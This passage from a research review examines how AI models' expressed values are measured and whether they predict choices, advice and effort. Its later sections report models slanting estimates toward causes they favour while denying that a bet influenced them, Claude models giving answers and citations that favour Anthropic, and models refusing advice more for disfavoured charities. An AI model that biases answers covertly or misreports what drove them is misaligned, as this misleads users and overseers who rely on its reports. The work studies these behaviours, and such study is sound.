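The correlations for topic and role understate how stable the models' order is, because each topic and role has its own scenarios. Didenko and colleagues estimate that differences between scenarios would limit the correlations for role to about .80 and .56 even if the models' order never changed. Role still had the largest effect after allowing for such limits. Models chose the emancipative or secular option 80% of the time when judging someone else's behaviour, but 57% when acting as an agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked first or second in every role, while T-Lite, a Russian model, moved from 19th to 4th on the emancipative scale.

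The stable ranking may partly reflect a preference for one option position, because the options always appeared in the same order. Among the 141 scenarios that an automatic check could classify, the emancipative or secular option came second in 129. A model that simply favours the second option would therefore appear to favour emancipative or secular values in every role and both languages. Didenko and colleagues found no large order effect in a pilot study, but they did not keep the details. Rerunning the test in both orders would show how much option position affects the ranking.

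Evidence is mixed on whether the language of a test changes the values models express. In *GYROval*, translation into Russian moved scores by only about .03 on average. Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, gave the Political Compass Test to five models in English, Spanish and French. Of the ten pairs of models, four or five swapped places on an axis when the language changed, although some of those models had been close together. The overall pattern remained with new translations, but particular shifts changed. Levy Yeyati and colleagues also describe work by Weeber and colleagues that found very few differences across five European languages. One exception was that models supported environmental protection more in German, Spanish and Italian than in English. Researchers should therefore use the same language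 for every model when comparing models, and at least two independent translations when comparing languages.

Random variation between repeated runs affects models' answers less than changes of wording, options or answer format. *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026) asked models for moral judgements about stories and found that repeating an identical plain question produced a split verdict in only 2.5% of cases. Repetition can therefore make a sample look more informative than it is. Didenko and colleagues ran most models 30 times on each scenario, collecting about 6,750 answers per model, but the answers agreed so closely that a typical model's set held only as much information as about 227 independent answers. Reversing the options would have been a better use of the extra runs.

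### Forced choices and neutral answers

Models often avoid choosing an answer when the format allows it. Röttger and colleagues gave ten models the political propositions and the four answer options without requiring a choice. GPT-4 never chose one, and even the most compliant model, an early Mistral 7B, chose one only 76% of the time. The researchers examined 100 of the responses that did not fit the test. The model stressed that it could not hold opinions in 95 of them, argued for both sides in 63, and refused to answer in only 6.

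When a prompt tried to force a choice by saying that the user would otherwise lose their job, GPT-3.5 complied more often, but Llama 2 models stopped choosing. A study that keeps only valid answers will therefore over-represent models that comply under pressure.

Khan and colleagues revisited the claim by Mazeika and colleagues that GPT-4o values lives differently by country. On a four-point scale with no midpoint, GPT-4o favoured some countries over others. When they added a midpoint labelled "No preference", GPT-4o chose it for every pair of countries.

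This shows that the ranking is too weak, or too well controlled, to appear when the model can decline to rank. It doesn't prove that the original ranking was an artefact, because GPT-4o may have learned that equal treatment is the acceptable answer and still favour some countries when it has to allocate scarce help. Anyone who reports the forced result should also report the neutral one.

In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) measured how allowing neutral answers affects the agreement between models' stated and revealed preferences. They gave 24 models Chiu and colleagues' dilemmas and abstract comparisons of values, and measured agreement by the rank correlation between the stated and revealed rankings. They varied whether the models could also answer that the two options were equal or that it depended.

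| Abstract comparisons | Dilemmas | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Forced | Forced | Varied widely between models; about .2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral allowed | Forced | Higher for most models; about .7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral allowed | Neutral allowed | Near zero or negative for many models |

When the abstract comparisons allowed a neutral answer, models gave one between 48% and 100% of the time. Mahajan and colleagues dropped those answers and ranked each value by the share of the remaining comparisons it won.

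Dropping neutral answers tends to keep the strong preferences, leaving fewer comparisons with less noise. Let s be how strongly a model favours a first value over a second, and e a push from the wording or the order of the options. In a forced choice, the model picks the first value whenever s + e is above zero. If e is equally likely to be +1 or −1, a weak preference of s = 0.5 comes out the wrong way half the time. Suppose instead that the model can answer neutrally, and chooses a value only when s + e is above 1.2 or below −1.2. With the same weak preference, the total is 1.5 when e = +1, so the model picks the first value, and −0.5 when e = −1, so it answers neutrally. A strong preference of s = 3 gives totals of 4 and 2, so the model picks the first value both times.

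The .7 is the most credible of the three results, but it estimates only how well a model's firmly stated priorities match its choices when it has to choose. The .2 is probably too low an estimate of this, because it mixes firm priorities with preferences close to 50/50. The figures around zero mostly reflect a shortage of data. Some small Mistral models gave neutral answers in nearly all the dilemmas, so their revealed rankings are based on very few choices.

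Even the .7 correlation needs caution. With 16 values, correlations between unrelated rankings would scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about .26. Dropping comparisons also means that values are no longer all compared with the same alternatives, so privacy could rank first because only its comparisons with weakly preferred values remain. The forced baseline followed Chiu and colleagues' protocol, in which the questions vary more in wording, so more consistent wording may account for part of the improvement. The explanation also assumes that a neutral answer signals a weak preference, but a model that has learned to answer "it depends" to any moral question will do so even when its preference is strong.

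Researchers should therefore always report the figure with the share of neutral answers. A forced dilemma is the right comparison for a purchasing agent that must place an order today. But if the agent can ask the client first, a score that discards answers like "it depends" leaves out what the agent would often do. Researchers could count a neutral answer as half a win, as chess ratings do with draws, although models that nearly always abstain would still be hard to rank.

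Mahajan and colleagues also tried to make models more consistent by putting each model's stated ranking of values into its system prompt, with a definition of every value and an instruction to favour the higher-ranked value in any conflict. A few small models, such as Ministral 3B, became modestly more consistent, but many models became less consistent, including all the Claude models.

The reminder should have helped if the gap existed only because models lose track of their priorities in a complicated dilemma, but a model could follow the instruction exactly and still score badly. It had to work out for itself which values each action served, while the scoring used labels that another model had assigned. The instruction also told it to consider only the highest-ranked value on each side, whereas the score credited every value attached to the chosen action. Mahajan and colleagues point out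 that reminders work better with fewer values. They cite *Generative Value Conflicts Reveal LLM Priorities*, in which Liu and colleagues (2025) improved alignment with a target ranking by about 23% with three values but only about 4% with six.

### Ratings, choices and free answers

Most people who use a model don't give it a list of options. According to Mahajan and colleagues, Liu and colleagues found that models moved from "protective" toward "personal" values when they were no longer limited to two choices. A model that picks the cautious option in a test might therefore give more weight to what the user wants when it writes its own reply. If so, a forced-choice ranking would be biased in a consistent direction, and asking more questions of the same type would not correct the bias.

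Chetvergov and colleagues compared formats more directly, using the same 5,144 situations for each. A model rated each possible response separately, chose between pairs of responses, and wrote its own answer. They then derived a ranking of Schwartz's ten values from each format. Across 17 model versions, the median correlation was .73 between ratings and choices, .50 between choices and written answers, and .43 between ratings and written answers. Didenko and colleagues point out that, in the same study, the median correlation between the 40-item Portrait Values Questionnaire and the written answers was only .04.

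Part of this drop comes from the scoring. Unlike a numerical rating, a paragraph has to be interpreted to identify the values it expresses, and Chetvergov and colleagues found that automatic methods for doing this often disagree. Four methods agreed with a fifth, used as the reference, on the leading value in between 31% and 82% of answers. When Moore and colleagues scored free answers only as supporting or opposing a position, models were generally only somewhat less consistent than in multiple choice.

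Chetvergov and colleagues later offered models their own free-text answers alongside prepared alternatives, in both orders. The models usually chose their own answers, with a median score of .79 on a scale from −1 to +1, where +1 means that the model always did so. They often made this choice even when the values inferred from those answers did not match their earlier ratings. The models may have been following priorities that the scoring methods describe badly, or they may prefer text in their own style.

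### No value, or a poor measurement of one

A low correlation between formats is compatible with either conclusion. Random error in two measures lowers the correlation between them according to

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

How to interpret the .43 correlation between ratings and free answers depends on how reliable each ranking is. If each had a reliability of .5, the true correlation would be .86, and the two formats would be noisy measures of nearly the same priorities. With reliabilities of .9, it would be only .48, and the formats would elicit substantially different priorities.

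Averaging over many wordings, orders and scenarios can help show whether answer formats only add noise or bring out different priorities. It should bring the rankings from different formats closer together if the differences are noise, but otherwise it will make each ranking more precise without removing the differences. Noise is the better explanation for the effects of wording and option order, at least in large models, since their rankings barely change with rewording and showing both orders cancels a constant preference for one position. The question is still open for free text. The scoring methods are too unreliable to settle it, though the shift that Liu and colleagues found had a consistent direction, which noise would not produce.

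Stability may also vary by topic within a single model. Röttger and colleagues suggest that models have something like a stable character on some propositions and draw from a range of possible opinions on others. Llama 3's scores fit that description, with firm answers on women's rights and near reversals on euthanasia. If a model has no priority between a cleaner river and fifty new jobs, "it depends" would be its accurate answer. A forced choice could then produce a score near 50–50 that changes with the wording, which would look like measurement error even though there is no hidden priority to measure.

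Even if a model's value priorities can be measured precisely, they may change after a user argues against them. In *Probing the Plasticity and Correlation of LLM Value Systems*, Tang, Pan and colleagues (2026) tried to change the value rankings of eight models with methods such as persuasion, personas and direct instructions. The rankings of large models moved much more than those of small ones. Large models seem to be less affected by a question's form and more by its content, including arguments for a different ranking.

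## Whether expressed values predict opinions and choices in described situations

A model that ranks nature above wealth in a questionnaire may or may not favour nature when given a particular dilemma. Researchers can check by asking about values in one conversation, describing a situation in another and comparing the answers, without trying to change the model's values in between. Shen and colleagues did this with seven models, using a test called ValueActionLens. The test covers 7,392 combinations of value, country and topic, drawn from 12 countries. For each combination, a language model wrote one action that supports the value and one that goes against it, making 14,784 actions in total. When 27 people from nine of the countries reviewed a sample of 90 actions, they judged that 88% reflected the intended stance on the value.

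### Ratings and matching actions

In one test, Shen and colleagues told models to suppose that they came from India and asked how strongly they agreed with social power, described as "control over others, dominance", as a value at work. One model disagreed, but when asked in a separate run to choose between two actions, it picked the one that begins "I make decisions for my team, delegate tasks effectively". Shen and colleagues count this as a value-action gap and a possible threat to people's autonomy. This is debatable because someone can reject dominance and still think that a team leader should make decisions and delegate tasks.

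The researchers used eight wordings for each task and averaged the answers on a scale from 0 (agree) to 1 (disagree). The alignment distance is the absolute difference between the two averages, so averages of .8 for social power and .2 for the action would give a distance of .6. The alignment ranking orders the 56 values by this distance within a country or topic. In the Philippines, for example, GPT-4o-mini's widest gap was for choosing one's own goals, but the gap for that value was small in the United States.

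For the alignment rate, they rounded each average to "agree" or "disagree" and calculated an F1 score:

F1 = 2n / (2n + mismatches)

Here n is the number of combinations in which the model disagreed with the value and also chose the action against it. Overall rates ranged from .18 for GPT-3.5 to .56 for GPT-4o-mini, which sounds poor. Yet each model's answers mismatched in only 14% to 19% of the combinations. The rate is low because models agree with most values, and the F1 score gives no credit when a model agrees with a value and then acts on it. GPT-4o-mini's published figures imply roughly this breakdown:

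| | Chose the action that fits | Chose the action against |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the value | 5,510 | 415 |
| Disagreed with the value | 729 | 740 |

If the researchers had scored agreement instead of disagreement, the same answers would have given an F1 of about .91. A comparison with chance is more informative than either score. Unrelated ratings and choices with the same totals would match 71% of the time and have an F1 of about .18 for disagreement. GPT-4o-mini's matched 85% of the time, so its ratings did help predict its choices. GPT-3.5 chose the action that expressed the value almost regardless of its rating. By the same calculation, it disagreed with the value in about 1,540 combinations but chose the action against it in only about 190.

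Some of GPT-4o-mini's success may only reflect common opinion, since the values it rejected were mainly social power, authority, wealth, obedience and detachment. A more demanding test would vary the setting for a single value, to see whether a model that rates loyalty higher in family life than in politics also chooses more loyal actions in family situations.

Reasoning step by step before responding doesn't seem to make models more likely to act on their values. In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o's alignment rate fell from .451 to .422 when it reasoned this way. A drop this small is weak evidence that reasoning does harm, but it counts against the idea that models act on their values if they reason first.

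### Dilemmas in which values compete

In ValueActionLens, a model can endorse many values without having to choose between them. *Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) makes models choose. The researchers collected 3,000 Reddit posts in which people describe problems with work, money, study, relationships or ethics. For each post, GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 each wrote ten actions, one for each of Schwartz's ten values, and the researchers arranged these 20 actions into five questions with four options each.

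In one post, a mother learns that her three-year-old's father plans to take the boy to his new partner's house without having consulted her. The options are to insist on being consulted in future, to propose a meeting about their agreement, to think of the fun the boy will have, or to remind the father of the family's traditions. Ten models from American and Chinese companies answered dilemmas like this one and, separately, the 40-item Portrait Values Questionnaire. Forty-seven people also completed the questionnaire and answered 107 of the dilemmas each.

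The comparison pairs how highly the questionnaire places each of ten values with how often the respondent chose the option that expresses it. The correlation was .32 for models and .41 for people. Huang and colleagues describe this as a gap between knowing and acting that models share with people. But with only ten values, a correlation of .32 has a 95% confidence interval from about −.39 to .79. This is too wide to establish that models are less consistent than people, or that the link between values and choices is weak in either group.

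Four of the models could usually identify the option that best reflected a named value. When told to pick it, they succeeded 88.7% of the time on average. They did slightly worse when told to answer as a person who holds the value, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's success rate fell by 3.9 percentage points.

A more likely reason for the low correlation is that some options are better advice. Few people would tell a worried mother to lecture her former partner about family traditions, however much they value tradition. How often a respondent chooses the traditional option depends heavily on how often that option is sensible advice. The results fit this explanation, because the average choices of the models and of the people correlated at .99, even though individual people differed.

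### Why similar models cannot reveal a link

The models also resembled one another. Across the ten values, the scenario choices of every pair of models correlated at .99 or higher. Their questionnaire profiles correlated above .85, except for Gemini's, which averaged .70 with the others. But the profiles of some pairs of people had correlations as low as −.79. Part of the spread among people is noise, since each person answered only 107 questions, while most models answered all 15,000 in five wordings.

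This similarity is a problem for a company that wants to choose among the models by their values. If all ten rate nature about equally and make nearly the same choices, there is almost no variation to correlate. Psychologists call this restriction of range. Height helps in basketball, for example, but it will hardly predict who scores among players who are all within a centimetre of two metres.

Suppose that, in a varied group of models, values and choices correlate r. In a group where the values vary less, but where the same difference in values still goes with the same average difference in choices, the expected correlation is

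r′ = ur / √(1 − r² + u²r²)

where u is the standard deviation of the values in the narrow group divided by that in the varied group. If r is .50 and the narrow group has a fifth of the spread, r′ is only about .11. Detecting a correlation that small reliably would take roughly 600 models. With ten models, a correlation has to exceed .63 to reach statistical significance, so a study of ten similar models would probably find nothing even if values strongly guided choices. Measurement error lowers the correlation further, because the error stays the same size while the real differences shrink.

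The models may be alike because of how companies train them. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of the field, reports that alignment training, which teaches models to behave as their developers intend, makes the values they express more uniform. The models may also differ in ways the dilemmas don't reveal, if most dilemmas have one option that any competent adviser would choose. Researchers can address this by choosing harder dilemmas.

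### Situations built from the rated statements

Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, used the statements that models rated to build dilemmas on which people disagree. The statements came from psychological questionnaires on empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness, which are traits rather than values in Schwartz's sense. The researchers turned 155 statements into claims about giving advice. For example, a statement about putting oneself in another person's shoes when upset became a recommendation that upset people try to do so.

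Gemini 3 then wrote 16 requests for advice from each statement, each with one course of action that follows the statement and one that contradicts it. After review, 2,262 of these scenarios remained, each approved by all three reviewers, and ten people said which action they preferred in each. In one scenario, a user has five minutes to buy a cheap trip to Iceland and hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. All ten people preferred to wait, but Grok 4 advised booking the trip.

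Each of 25 models wrote 20 short replies to every scenario, and another model classified which action each reply recommended. Taubenfeld and colleagues compared this advice with the models' self-ratings only on scenarios where fewer than 70% of people agreed. They reasoned that even a cautious adviser might recommend acting at once when that is plainly right, so advice in an obvious case like the Iceland trip is weak evidence of a general tendency.

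Every model rated itself below the midpoint for impulsiveness, yet most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. This is limited evidence of inconsistency, because the midpoint of a seven-point scale doesn't correspond to recommending the impulsive action half the time. The researchers had also deliberately kept scenarios in which a large minority or a small majority of people preferred that action, and many of those people might also call themselves cautious. The people surveyed didn't rate the statements, so the models' self-ratings can't be compared with theirs.

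Two other findings don't depend on where the midpoint lies. A model's self-rating often failed to predict whether it would give more impulsive or more empathetic advice than other models. Within a single model, stronger agreement with a statement did not reliably go with advice that followed the statement, and for several traits the relationship was reversed. The questions matched the situations about as closely as a questionnaire allows, so by the principle of compatibility the ratings should have predicted the advice well.

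Even here, the models' answers vary too little to allow a strong comparison between models. When the researchers pooled one reply from each of ten model families, at least 83% of the replies on average recommended the same action, including on scenarios that split people evenly. The comparison within a model avoids this problem because it relies on differences between statements, so it is stronger evidence against self-ratings as predictors. However, the text gives no coefficients, so a modest link may remain.

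### Stated costs and the costs that choices imply

People can always dispute whether an action expresses empathy or social power. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) reduced this problem in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* by studying medical decisions, where the priorities are how much worse it is to miss an illness than to raise a false alarm, and how bad it is to delay the decision.

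They described patients from four areas (heart disease, diabetes, children's fevers and crying infants) to DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout and two settings of GPT-5. In one prompt the model estimated the probability p that the patient had the condition. In another it diagnosed illness, diagnosed no illness or deferred. If a false alarm costs F, a missed illness M and deferral D, the expected costs of these decisions are

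diagnose illness: F(1 − p)

diagnose no illness: Mp

defer: D

The researchers assumed that the model tends to pick the option with the lowest expected cost, and searched for the costs that made its actual decisions most probable. They also asked the model directly what costs it would use.

Suppose a patient has a 30% chance of illness, and a model's stated values are 10 for a missed illness (M), 1 for a false alarm (F) and 0.5 for deferring (D). The expected losses are 0.7 for diagnosing illness, 3 for diagnosing no illness and 0.5 for deferring, so the model should defer. But if its other decisions fit an M of 2 and a D of 0.8, the expected losses are 0.7, 0.6 and 0.8, and it should diagnose no illness. In the real data, all the models overstated how much worse their decisions treated a missed illness than a false alarm.

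The table gives the share of decisions that matched what each set of costs would recommend.

| Model | Costs the model stated | Costs fitted to its decisions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 82% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 75% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41% | 73% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 61% |

Guessing at random among three decisions would match a third of the time, and the costs that GPT-5 stated with minimal reasoning predicted its decisions less accurately than that. Asking for the costs in a specific patient's case raised the match rate by a few percentage points for two of the models and lowered it for DeepSeek.

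The comparison unfairly favoured the fitted costs, however, because Yamin and colleagues appear to have scored them on the same decisions from which they derived them. The table therefore shows how well the fitted costs describe past decisions and doesn't test whether they predict later ones. Three numbers can't overfit many cases by much, but a model that nearly always makes the same decision is easy to describe, and some of these models deferred almost every time. The researchers tested prediction better when they gave the models a set of costs to follow. The fitted costs helped to forecast how much each model's decisions would improve, and the forecasts correlated with the results at .56.

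The fitted costs also depended on the prompt. The models deferred less when the prompt included a probability, even one they had estimated themselves earlier, and the costs implied by their decisions changed accordingly. A hospital that worked out a model's priorities from one prompt could not assume that they would hold after it changed the prompt.

### Generous in simple choices, selfish in games

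Preferences inferred from choices may also forecast poorly, because choices in one kind of task may not carry over to another. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, gave three open-weight models 15 sets of simple choices, mostly adapted from behavioural economics, such as how to divide money with another person or whether to give some up for an environmental cause. The models then played three games with a scripted partner, whose rule the models knew. In each round, players chose how many of ten tokens to contribute to a common good, or how heavily to draw on a shared resource.

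The researchers described both sets of choices with one formula for the value of an outcome:

U = m[(1 − a)X + aY] − e|X − Y| + vE

X is the model's own earnings, Y is the partner's, and E is the effect on the environment. The weights m, e and v measure how much money, equality and the environment count in the model's choices, and a is the share of the money weight given to the partner's earnings. Suppose that contributing one token costs the model 0.6 after returns and earns the partner 0.8. If a is 0.5, the weighted amounts are −0.3 and +0.4, so contributing is worthwhile. If a is 0, only the model's loss of 0.6 matters.

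In the simple choices, all three models had an a of about .5, which means they gave the partner's money as much weight as their own. In the games, a was close to zero. The weight on the environment was also high in the simple choices and much lower in the games, where it was almost zero for all three models when they shared a resource.

Poor planning can't fully explain the difference. When Abels and colleagues looked only at final rounds, where players have no future to plan for, every model in every game still earned more for itself than its simple choices predicted. A request to divide money may make the generous answer obvious, much as Song and colleagues found that questionnaire items reveal what they measure. Or a model may treat a game as something to win. Abels and colleagues described each game in only one way, so their results can't distinguish these explanations.

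Preferences inferred from one game helped predict choices in another. When the researchers gave the models personas with different priorities, a formula fitted in one game usually predicted the chosen action in a second game at least as well as assuming that the model followed its persona's priorities perfectly. The persona's instructions were present in both games, so they explain some of this predictive success. Even so, someone forecasting a purchasing agent's orders would do better to study its decisions in similar tenders than how it divides money in a game.

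### Opinions, and questions in a single conversation

None of these studies asked for an opinion on a public question such as a carbon tax. The closest is *Value–Action Alignment in Large Language Models under Privacy–Prosocial Conflict* (Chen, Yu and Hu, 2026), which gave models three questionnaires in a row, on concern for privacy, willingness to help others, and acceptance of data sharing. People who care about privacy are expected to be less willing to accept data sharing, while those who want to help others, perhaps by contributing to medical research, are expected to be more willing. The researchers estimated both links together and checked whether each ran in the expected direction. The models had stable profiles but differed considerably in how well these links matched the human pattern.

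Chen and colleagues treat acceptance of data sharing as the model's action, but it is closer to an opinion, since the model only rates how acceptable sharing would be and shares no data. The model also answered all three questionnaires in one session, with its earlier answers still in its context, so priming could produce the links between its answers.

The design can therefore show how a model combines two competing attitudes once both have been stated in the conversation. This is relevant to a chatbot whose user has spent ten minutes discussing privacy. The design can't show that a model's concern for privacy will shape its opinion in a new conversation.

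Other evidence on opinions is indirect. Moore and colleagues found that large models answer related questions on a topic fairly consistently, which shows that one opinion predicts another but doesn't test whether values predict opinions. Mazeika and colleagues inferred utilities for outcomes, including the adoption of a carbon tax, from models' choices between them. Because some of those choices are about the tax itself, the utilities don't provide a separate measure of how much a model values nature. Moral instructions in a prompt can shift a model's opinions, but this doesn't show whether they depend on values the model already expresses. Whether a model's rating of nature predicts its view of a carbon tax in a separate conversation remains largely untested.

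### Why a described choice is still an answer

A model that picks the delegating action in ValueActionLens does not actually delegate anything. People also answer hypothetical questions differently from how they act, but for a language model the description removes difficulties it would face when acting. The description identifies the choice, lists the options and leaves out most of what would compete for the model's attention.

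A purchasing agent could prefer the cleaner supplier in every written dilemma and still order from the other one because it never opened page 30 of the bid, where the emissions figures were. If it did read them, it would have to justify the price to the client and keep to its decision when the supplier's website failed. Questions with two options don't test any of these steps. The games come somewhat closer, because one round's decision affects the next, but the tokens have no value outside the game.

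The distinction is less sharp for advice, because recommending something to a user is itself a form of behaviour. The replies that Taubenfeld and colleagues collected resemble those a person asking about a trip to Iceland might receive. However, the prompt limited each reply to two sentences and required the model to recommend exactly one of two options. In early trials without those instructions, most models often replied that either option was possible.

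## Whether expressed values show in advice, effort and action

People who ask a chatbot which charity to support usually do not care which one the chatbot prefers. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether the advice follows the model's preferences anyway. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, studied five leading models, which they do not name.

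They first asked each model which of two entities it preferred, for every pair among 72 entities that do different kinds of work, and computed Elo ratings from the choices. Each model also ranked 36 of the entities in a single answer, and this ranking correlated with the Elo ranking at .91 or .92. Then, in separate queries, a simulated user asked which of two entities to donate to. Ratings computed from this advice correlated with the preference ratings at .94 to .98. When the user asked how to divide $100,000 among 36 entities, the correlations were .80 to .91.

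The queries were separate, so earlier answers could not have primed the advice. Slama and colleagues also compared entities within each model, so they could find a link between expressed values and advice even if all five models had nearly identical values.

"Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I donate to?" are very similar questions when they concern the same two charities. A model that rates one charity as doing more good has a reason to name it both times. The advice prompt also acknowledged that the decision was subjective, which Slama and colleagues say may have encouraged the models to use their own preferences. The correlations show that a model's stated preferences predict its advice very well, but not that the preferences made the advice any worse.

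Refusals are more revealing, because nobody asked the models to refuse. The models often declined to recommend a donation, so the researchers repeated each query up to 100 times and counted the attempts it took to get an answer. All five models needed more attempts for entities they preferred less, with correlations of .57 to .83. In three of the models, 96–99% of refusals to choose between entities in the most preferred quarter described the decision as a personal one. For the least preferred quarter, only 51–61% of refusals gave that reason, and more of them cited a need to stay neutral.

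A user who gets such a refusal can't tell that the model would have answered if asked about a different pair of charities. The preference may not be what causes the refusal, however. If developers train models to be wary of contentious organisations, that training could both lower an organisation's rating and make the model reluctant to discuss it.

### Accuracy and task success

Slama and colleagues next looked for an effect on the quality of a model's work. The user said they were in a competition and needed help with yes-or-no questions about short passages. Correct answers would win money for a named entity.

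Two models were more accurate when the money would go to entities they preferred, with correlations of .55 and .64 across the 72 entities. The effect was consistent but tiny. For the model with the higher correlation, accuracy was 88.9% for the least preferred entities and 89.5% for the most preferred, a difference of about 64 correct answers out of 9,427. Two other models showed no significant relationship. The fifth, Model D, tended to be slightly less accurate for entities it preferred, the opposite of what its preferences would suggest. It also more often refused to answer when those entities would benefit.

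The researchers then gave the models tools for running code and searching the web. The models attempted 53 research tasks and 16 hacking challenges, each framed as raising money for one of their five favourite or five least favourite entities. No model's success rate differed significantly between its favourite and least favourite entities.

These tests could have missed a moderate effect. Each model attempted the research tasks 1,325 times for its favourite entities and 1,325 times for its least favourite, and the hacking challenges 400 times for each group. If a model succeeds about 70% of the time and the attempts are independent, the tests would miss a difference of less than about 3.5 percentage points on the research tasks, or 6 on the hacking challenges, more than half the time. They would almost certainly miss an effect as small as the one on the reading questions.

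### Rewards for good work

A model that already answers nine out of ten reading questions correctly can't do much better. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* reports an experiment with tasks that leave more room for improvement. Seven models wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical incidents, and translated Chinese passages into English. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's text won.

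The researchers had already fitted utilities for these outcomes from each model's own choices. For every comparison, they took one outcome from the top third of the model's ranking and one from the bottom third. With DeepSeek V3.2, for example, a top outcome was a two-trillion-dollar programme for renewable energy, and a bottom one was a nationwide ban on abortion. The model wrote two texts, one with each outcome as the reward. Three other models, which did not see the rewards, judged which text was better, with the pair shown in both orders.

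Across 8,400 pairs, the text written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons that were not ties (95% interval 48.7–53.6%). None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage. More than half the pairs were ties, so even at the top of that interval, the text written for the preferred outcome would have been better in about 25% of all pairs and worse in about 21%. The experiment rules out a strong effect on quality but could not have detected one as small as the 64 extra answers.

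The 51.2% on its own could have several uninteresting explanations: the judges might fail to recognise slightly better writing, or the models might already be writing as well as they can or ignoring anything a prompt says about sponsors. Researchers address such doubts with positive controls, which are conditions that should produce an effect if the experiment is working. The table compares the results, excluding ties.

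| First prompt | Second prompt | Comparisons won by the first |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred reward | Dispreferred reward | 51.2% |
| Preferred reward | Standard reward (care at a children's hospital) | 48.6% |
| Standard reward plus a plea for maximum effort | Standard reward | 76.8% |
| Model told it is "world-class" at the task | Model told it is "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% |

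The plea for effort improved the writing in 25 of the 28 combinations, so the models could do better than they did with the standard prompt, and the judges could recognise better work. A preferred reward did not improve the writing. The plea also lengthened the incident reports by an average of 66 words, while the preferred reward added fewer than two. The harmful outcomes lowered quality, so the models do not simply ignore what their success would lead to.

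Together these controls make the 51.2% result informative. An ordinary preference, such as ranking one policy above another, seems to give a model little or no incentive to write better. Larger differences in utility didn't reliably produce larger effects, and letting the models reason before writing made no difference.

The controls do not show that a reward of any kind can improve the models' writing. A plea for effort is an instruction, so it shows that models write better when told to. The results for harmful outcomes also complicate the conclusion that preferences have no motivating force. The researchers chose causes that developers had probably trained models to reject, and the models did worse work for them. That looks like a value affecting effort, although developers instil this value deliberately and most models share it.

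### Giraffe spots and a bet

In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) found much larger effects when the answer itself determined the outcome. They asked models to estimate quantities that nobody can look up, such as the total number of black spots on all living giraffes.

The researchers first asked a model the question many times without the note described below and took the median answer, say 30 million. They then added a note in which the user mentions a bet with a friend. In one version, money goes to a good cause if the model's estimate is above 30 million and to a bad cause otherwise. The other version swaps the causes. Both versions ask for the most accurate estimate possible.

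The bet has no bearing on how many spots giraffes have. A model that ignores it should therefore land on the good side half the time, averaged over the two versions. If p is the share of estimates that do land there, Betley and colleagues define the bias as

bias = 2(p − 0.5)

This also estimates the share of answers that the bet influenced. If the bet steers 80 of 100 answers to the good side and the other 20 split evenly, 90 answers land on the good side and the formula gives 0.8.

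Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all had a bias of about 0.8 on nine questions of this kind. GPT-5.6 had the lowest bias among the leading models, at 0.16, meaning about 58% of its estimates favoured the good cause.

A summary of Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning shows how this can happen. The good cause would benefit if the estimate was no higher than 40 million. The summary begins with an estimate of 54 million and a note that the model should ignore the attempt to influence it. The model then revised its assumptions about the number of spots per giraffe, which lowered the estimate to 52.6 million and then to 48 million, described as "my honest answer regardless of how the question is framed". It then lowered the estimate to 41 million and finally to 36 million. Each revision was defensible, but the model stopped revising once the estimate was below 40 million.

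It is less clear whose values produce the bias. The bias was at or near its highest when no charity was involved and the only consequence was that the user and the friend might have to run 200 metres naked. When the estimate only decided whether the user or the friend would choose the charity, Claude models still favoured the user, though less strongly. Some of the bias may therefore come from a tendency to please or protect the user, which training also encourages.

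### What the models disclosed

No single estimate can show whether the bet influenced it, because an unbiased model would also land on the good side half the time. Betley and colleagues therefore calculated how much of the bias the models' statements could account for. In an invented example, 90 of 100 estimates land on the good side, so about 80 must be biased, with the other 20 split evenly between the two sides. In its reasoning for those 90 estimates, the model admits that the bet mattered in 30, does not mention it in 20 and denies any influence in 40. Even if every estimate in the first two groups is biased, they account for only 50 of the 80, so at least 30 of the denials must be false.

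By this method, Claude models often denied a bias they had. Qwen 3.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro more often said in their reasoning that they were aiming for the good cause. For every model, most of the answers that users see did not mention the bias.

These denials are a problem for anyone who hopes to learn a model's priorities by asking, because they are wrong about what influenced the model's answer. They aren't necessarily lies, since a model could be trying to be accurate and not notice that it stops revising at a convenient point.

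### The AI bubble, grading and choosing activities

The other tasks resemble ordinary use more closely. In one, a user considering investing in an AI company asks how likely the AI bubble is to pop within five years. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic, which makes Claude, than when it was another company. GPT models showed no such difference for OpenAI, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave slightly higher probabilities for Google. Claude often mentioned a conflict of interest but rarely said that it had affected the estimate.

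A model might reasonably take the question to be about the company the user wants to invest in. To rule out this explanation, Betley and colleagues asked whether any company will reach human-level AI using language models, and included a quoted tweet that merely tagged one company. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 still gave more favourable answers when the tweet tagged Anthropic.

Such a bias can affect which research a model cites when it gives career advice. A user asked for research papers to help them choose between an interesting job and a better-paid, duller one. Claude Fable 5 cited a paper on how employees can make a dull job more meaningful in 50% of its answers when Anthropic was offering the new job, but in 15% when the user would be leaving Anthropic. The citation would look reasonable to the user in either case, because they would see only one version.

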